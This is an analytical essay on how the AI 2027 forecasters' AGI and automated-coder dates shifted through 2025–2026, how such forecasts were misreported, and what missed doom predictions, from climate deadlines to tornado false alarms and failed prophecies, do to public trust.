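Most people can't assess a technical argument about superintelligence, so they judge the people making it, and a date gives them something to check. If the date keeps changing, or passes without the predicted event, they may stop listening. *AI 2027* is a useful test case because its forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier again since April 2025, although 2027 hasn't begun.

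### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, none of which is extinction. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

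The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The AGI figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The others come from Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

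| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
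| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for AGI by about two and a half years in nine months. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with the scenario. The date changed in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

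In April 2026 the predicted dates moved earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the programming tasks they can complete. Kokotajlo estimated that this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Because a new Anthropic model had impressed him, he also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one. That reduction was a judgment, and a forecaster less impressed by the model would have given a later date from the same data.

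The November update relied on a new METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. In less than a year, they had reversed the assumption that had pushed their dates back the most.

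Others doubt that the new evidence justifies such strong conclusions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI's more detailed report on its own research showed only a small speedup on a similar measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings shortly before.

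### Median, most likely year and scenario year

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that AGI will arrive in each year. (The numbers are invented.)

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

The most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, with an 18% chance. The median is 2029, because the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is 51%. Someone who writes a scenario by choosing the most plausible next step each time will tend to finish near the most likely year, since the story leaves out the accidents that cause delays. So the same person can set a story in 2027 and give a median of 2029 without contradiction.

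A median can also move when nothing happens. Suppose 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining possibilities had a total chance of 74%, and half of that is 37%. The chances for 2028 to 2030 add up to

14 + 11 + 9 = 34

which falls short, so the new median is in 2031. Two years have passed and the forecast has moved back by two years. A skeptic may see this as an excuse, but it follows from the original numbers.

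Subtracting one median date from another also causes confusion. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking decades, and the possible delays from successive stages add up and push the later median back.

### What readers heard

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Romanian headline of HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* said that he had changed his mind. According to the article, he now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

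The AI Futures Project objected that several publications had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when every setting is at its median, which is a different kind of figure. The publications had also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the settings were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was still in 2029, and Lifland told AXRP that the *most likely* year for AGI had hardly changed. The forecasters admit that they hadn't reported their medians prominently. One of them said in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had contacted every publication and that only one replied, denying any mistake.

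The headlines also suggested that the danger had shrunk. When a reader of the same post asked how the forecasters' p(doom) had changed, one forecaster answered that bad news about governance and good news about the technical work roughly canceled out. The later date had not made that forecaster much more hopeful. Some coverage was more careful, such as an article in The Independent that quoted Kokotajlo's statement that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 even when the scenario came out.

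Both sides have found support in the forecasters' own assessments of *AI 2027*, which can make the scenario look too fast or too slow depending on the measure and date. In early 2026, the forecasters judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts replied that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November, the forecasters put AI's effect on research five months ahead of it.

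Supporters of *AI 2027* treated the November revision as a reason to act, and Lifland and colleagues used it to call for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that people should expect powerful AI sooner, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some readers were overreacting. He also wrote that past predictive failures "are not what is important". That is true of the danger itself, but less true when deciding how far to trust the forecasters.

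### The case that it is crying wolf

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asked the AI risk community to agree in advance to question its focus on doom if January 2028 felt much like mid-2025. He expected people to say instead that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still imminent. He compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

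Valentine's parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air, overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar, and had learned to dismiss them. He suggests that some people project an older, private distress onto a real problem, though he admits this theory is hard to test. He also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on the theory: fear helps people escape an immediate danger, such as a burning house, but years of alarm about a slow one only exhaust them.

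Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilization, and little even in the late nineteenth century, when some intellectuals worried about running out of coal. Such fear became widespread after the First World War and later extended to nuclear weapons, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI. The essay concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply, but accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

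#### Climate deadlines that passed

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* says that people confidently gave dates for ice-free Arctic summers and drowned cities, and didn't back down when those dates passed. It says AI warnings follow the same pattern, and points out that the climate writer Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. But the article is partisan and doesn't list the dates.

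In a 2021 study, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had expired without the catastrophe happening. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. The predictions were widely publicized and came from activists and politicians as well as scientists, so they show what the public is likely to have heard but aren't a fair measure of how accurate climate science has been.

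Some climate deadlines are much easier to check than others. In December 2009, Al Gore cited a 75% chance that the Arctic would be free of summer ice within five to seven years. In September 2016, more than four million square kilometers of ice remained. The scientist whose work Gore had cited said at the time that he would never give so exact a likelihood, so Gore had made the forecast more precise than its source. In March 2009, the future King Charles III said that the world had less than 100 months to change course before it risked catastrophic climate change. That deadline passed in 2017, but nobody could check his prediction because it was about when it would be too late to prevent the damage, not when the damage would occur.

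### How much should a missed date count?

People usually reply to Valentine that a probabilistic forecast isn't refuted when a single year passes without the predicted event. The first commenter on his post said that most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI between 2032 and 2037, so 2028 was the wrong time to judge them. The comment was written two and a half years before that date, so it can't be an excuse invented afterward.

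A miss should still count for something. Suppose a reader is equally inclined to trust a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 (roughly Kokotajlo's figure in early 2026) and a skeptic who gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster had given that result an 80% chance and the skeptic 98%. The reader's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 0.45

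or 45%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. The November update raised the stakes, because after the same miss, trust should fall to 40% for a forecaster who said 35% and to 26% for one who said 65%. Small misses add up too. After five separate 20% forecasts in which nothing happened, the figure would be about 27%.

A warning can't be tested if the speaker never gives a probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50% and others don't. If early 2027 passes without such AI, nobody will be able to say how wrong Anthropic was.

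The published record also allows a rough test of Valentine's Shepard tone. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI in 2018 was around 2070, 52 years away, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, about five years away. The expected wait therefore fell by about 47 years in about eight years. During 2025 alone, however, the median moved later by more than a year, so the wait grew, as Valentine had predicted.

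#### Old alarms and a new danger

Another reply is that failed predictions about overpopulation reveal little about AI. They do reveal something about how readily people predict the end of civilization. A simple way to estimate how much they should matter is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that before seeing any cases, we think every success rate is equally likely. After *n* alarms that all proved false, the chance that the next one is real is

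1 / (*n* + 2)

Palladium lists four kinds of technological danger that came before AI. If all four were false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, that the next warning is right. If we instead count 40 separate predictions, the chance is about 2%. The result depends mostly on how we count, but even 2% is far above the one in ten million that Price takes as the highest acceptable risk. Nuclear war remains possible and global warming is under way, so it is too early to call either a false alarm. Nobody would have survived to record an extinction warning that came true, so a record of only false alarms is less reassuring about extinction than about smaller disasters.

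Forecasters can dismiss every past mistake, including their own, by saying that AI is unlike anything before it. They can avoid this by naming earlier steps that others can check, as the AI Futures Project does with the automated coder. A good record on such steps also helps a forecaster's credibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented Kokotajlo through a scenario he wrote in 2021, which, according to the post, could pass for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

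#### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to phase them out. Scientists have since measured both the fall in these gases and the beginnings of the ozone layer's recovery, so each step in the explanation can be checked. It is less clear whether repairs prevented widespread Y2K computer failures. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them and very little went wrong, but countries that spent far less also had few problems.

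Valentine saw that admirers of *AI 2027* might defend a missed forecast by saying that the scenario had changed history by going viral. The Dossier makes the same complaint about predictions of mass layoffs, since forecasters can say that the danger was real if the jobs disappear and that the warning came just in time if they don't. To be credible, the defense needs an identifiable action, such as a canceled training run, and an estimate of the delay it caused. The November forecast applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Unless the forecasters say beforehand how much delay a given slowdown would explain, almost any pause by a company could excuse a miss.

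### What false alarms do to the public

Tornado warnings provide the best direct evidence. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, with no tornado following. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places with a higher share of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, after allowing for other differences between tornadoes and places.

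Surveys have been less consistent. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, which found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and whether people said they took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's earlier study used deaths and injuries, which are more reliable evidence than people's accounts of what they do. But they couldn't assign false alarms at random, and places with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons.

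In a randomized experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that warned of frost. A high rate of false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but slightly reducing the rate made no difference. Giving people the probability of frost improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions. This favors publishing probabilities with AI warnings, although p(doom) estimates have no equivalent to the thousands of past nights behind a frost forecast.

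In a 2020 study by Burgeno and Joslyn, changing a snowfall forecast reduced trust somewhat, but getting it wrong reduced trust more. If the same is true of AI forecasts, Kokotajlo was right to revise his dates in public instead of defending the 2027 date.

People tolerate frequent false alarms about tornadoes because they know that tornadoes happen. A forecaster who issues a warning whenever the chance of disaster is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, even with perfect judgment, but the disaster that does occur shows why the other warnings were worthwhile. No one would survive extinction to learn that lesson, so the public may be less patient with false alarms about it.

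There is little sign yet that the changes to predicted AI dates have reduced the public's attention. YouGov found about as much concern about AI ending the human race in spring 2026, after the January headlines about a delay, as in June 2025. This is weak evidence, because most respondents had probably never seen those headlines. Officials also kept listening; the AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Wennerberg criticized the November update the day after it appeared, but didn't mention that the dates had moved back and forth.

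### What failed dates do to believers

People who have built their lives around a prediction may react very differently to its failure from people who read about it in a newspaper. The most famous account of such believers is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin received a message that the group's devotion had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to seek it. Festinger explained this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because convincing others would make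 the members' own belief feel less foolish.

In 2025, Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly opened archives. Kelly found that the group had tried to win converts before the date, and that afterwards its members soon gave up their beliefs and the group fell apart. He also found that the researchers had influenced events, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority and the team inventing psychic messages. If Kelly is right, the book's central example shows nearly the opposite of what it has long been used to teach. Many laboratory experiments support cognitive dissonance, but they don't show that a failed prophecy makes a group try harder to recruit.

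Critics of AI warnings therefore can't rely on this case to predict that believers will double down in 2028. Believers might quietly leave instead. The radio preacher Harold Camping doubled down at first, moving the end of the world to October after the Rapture failed to occur on May 21, 2011, but the following year he admitted that he had been wrong to set a date.

Camping's followers clearly believed his prediction. Before the May date, the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered them $5 immediately or a larger amount, up to $500, four weeks later, and nearly all took the $5. Most people who worry about AI aren't this certain about a date, since someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 accepts that it may not arrive by then. But Valentine describes people who see no point in saving for retirement, and they could lose a great deal if they treat a median estimate as a fixed date.

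### Ways to state a date

Anyone who warns about AI has to decide how much to say about when.

| Way to state it | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed year | The title *AI 2027* | Easy to remember and check | Readers take it as a promise |
| Range with probabilities | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 | Honest about uncertainty, and others can score it | Headlines keep only one number |
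| Condition | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | No date to miss | Doesn't show how urgent the danger is |
| No date | The *Statement on AI Risk* | Easy for many people to support | Easy to postpone, and hard to prove wrong |

Lifland told AXRP that the title *AI 2027* helped make readers focus on timelines more than his team had anticipated, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the forecasters' median. He still thinks it taught many people that AGI could arrive soon. A title with a later date might have attracted less attention, but it wouldn't necessarily have caused less worry. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry.

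A range avoids the false precision of a single year, but it can be too wide to guide anyone. The figures in the table come from Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder, which did not reach a 90% chance until October 2070. Almost nothing that happens in the next few years could prove such a forecast wrong by itself. Many such forecasts by the same person can be tested together, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

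Governments can use a warning that gives a condition instead of a date to see what they would have to prevent. But such a warning can be hard to test. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it. The only direct test is to build it, and if they are right, nobody would survive to learn the result. They can make the claim easier to test by saying what they expect from weaker systems, and campaigners can add probabilities for when someone might build superintelligence.

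Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than we may have or if it depends on everything happening in 2027. The same applies to a public campaign. If a campaign tells people to act because disaster will come in 2027, and it doesn't come, the campaign will need another argument in January 2028. It can keep the same argument if it says instead that the danger could come that soon and that a treaty would take years to negotiate.
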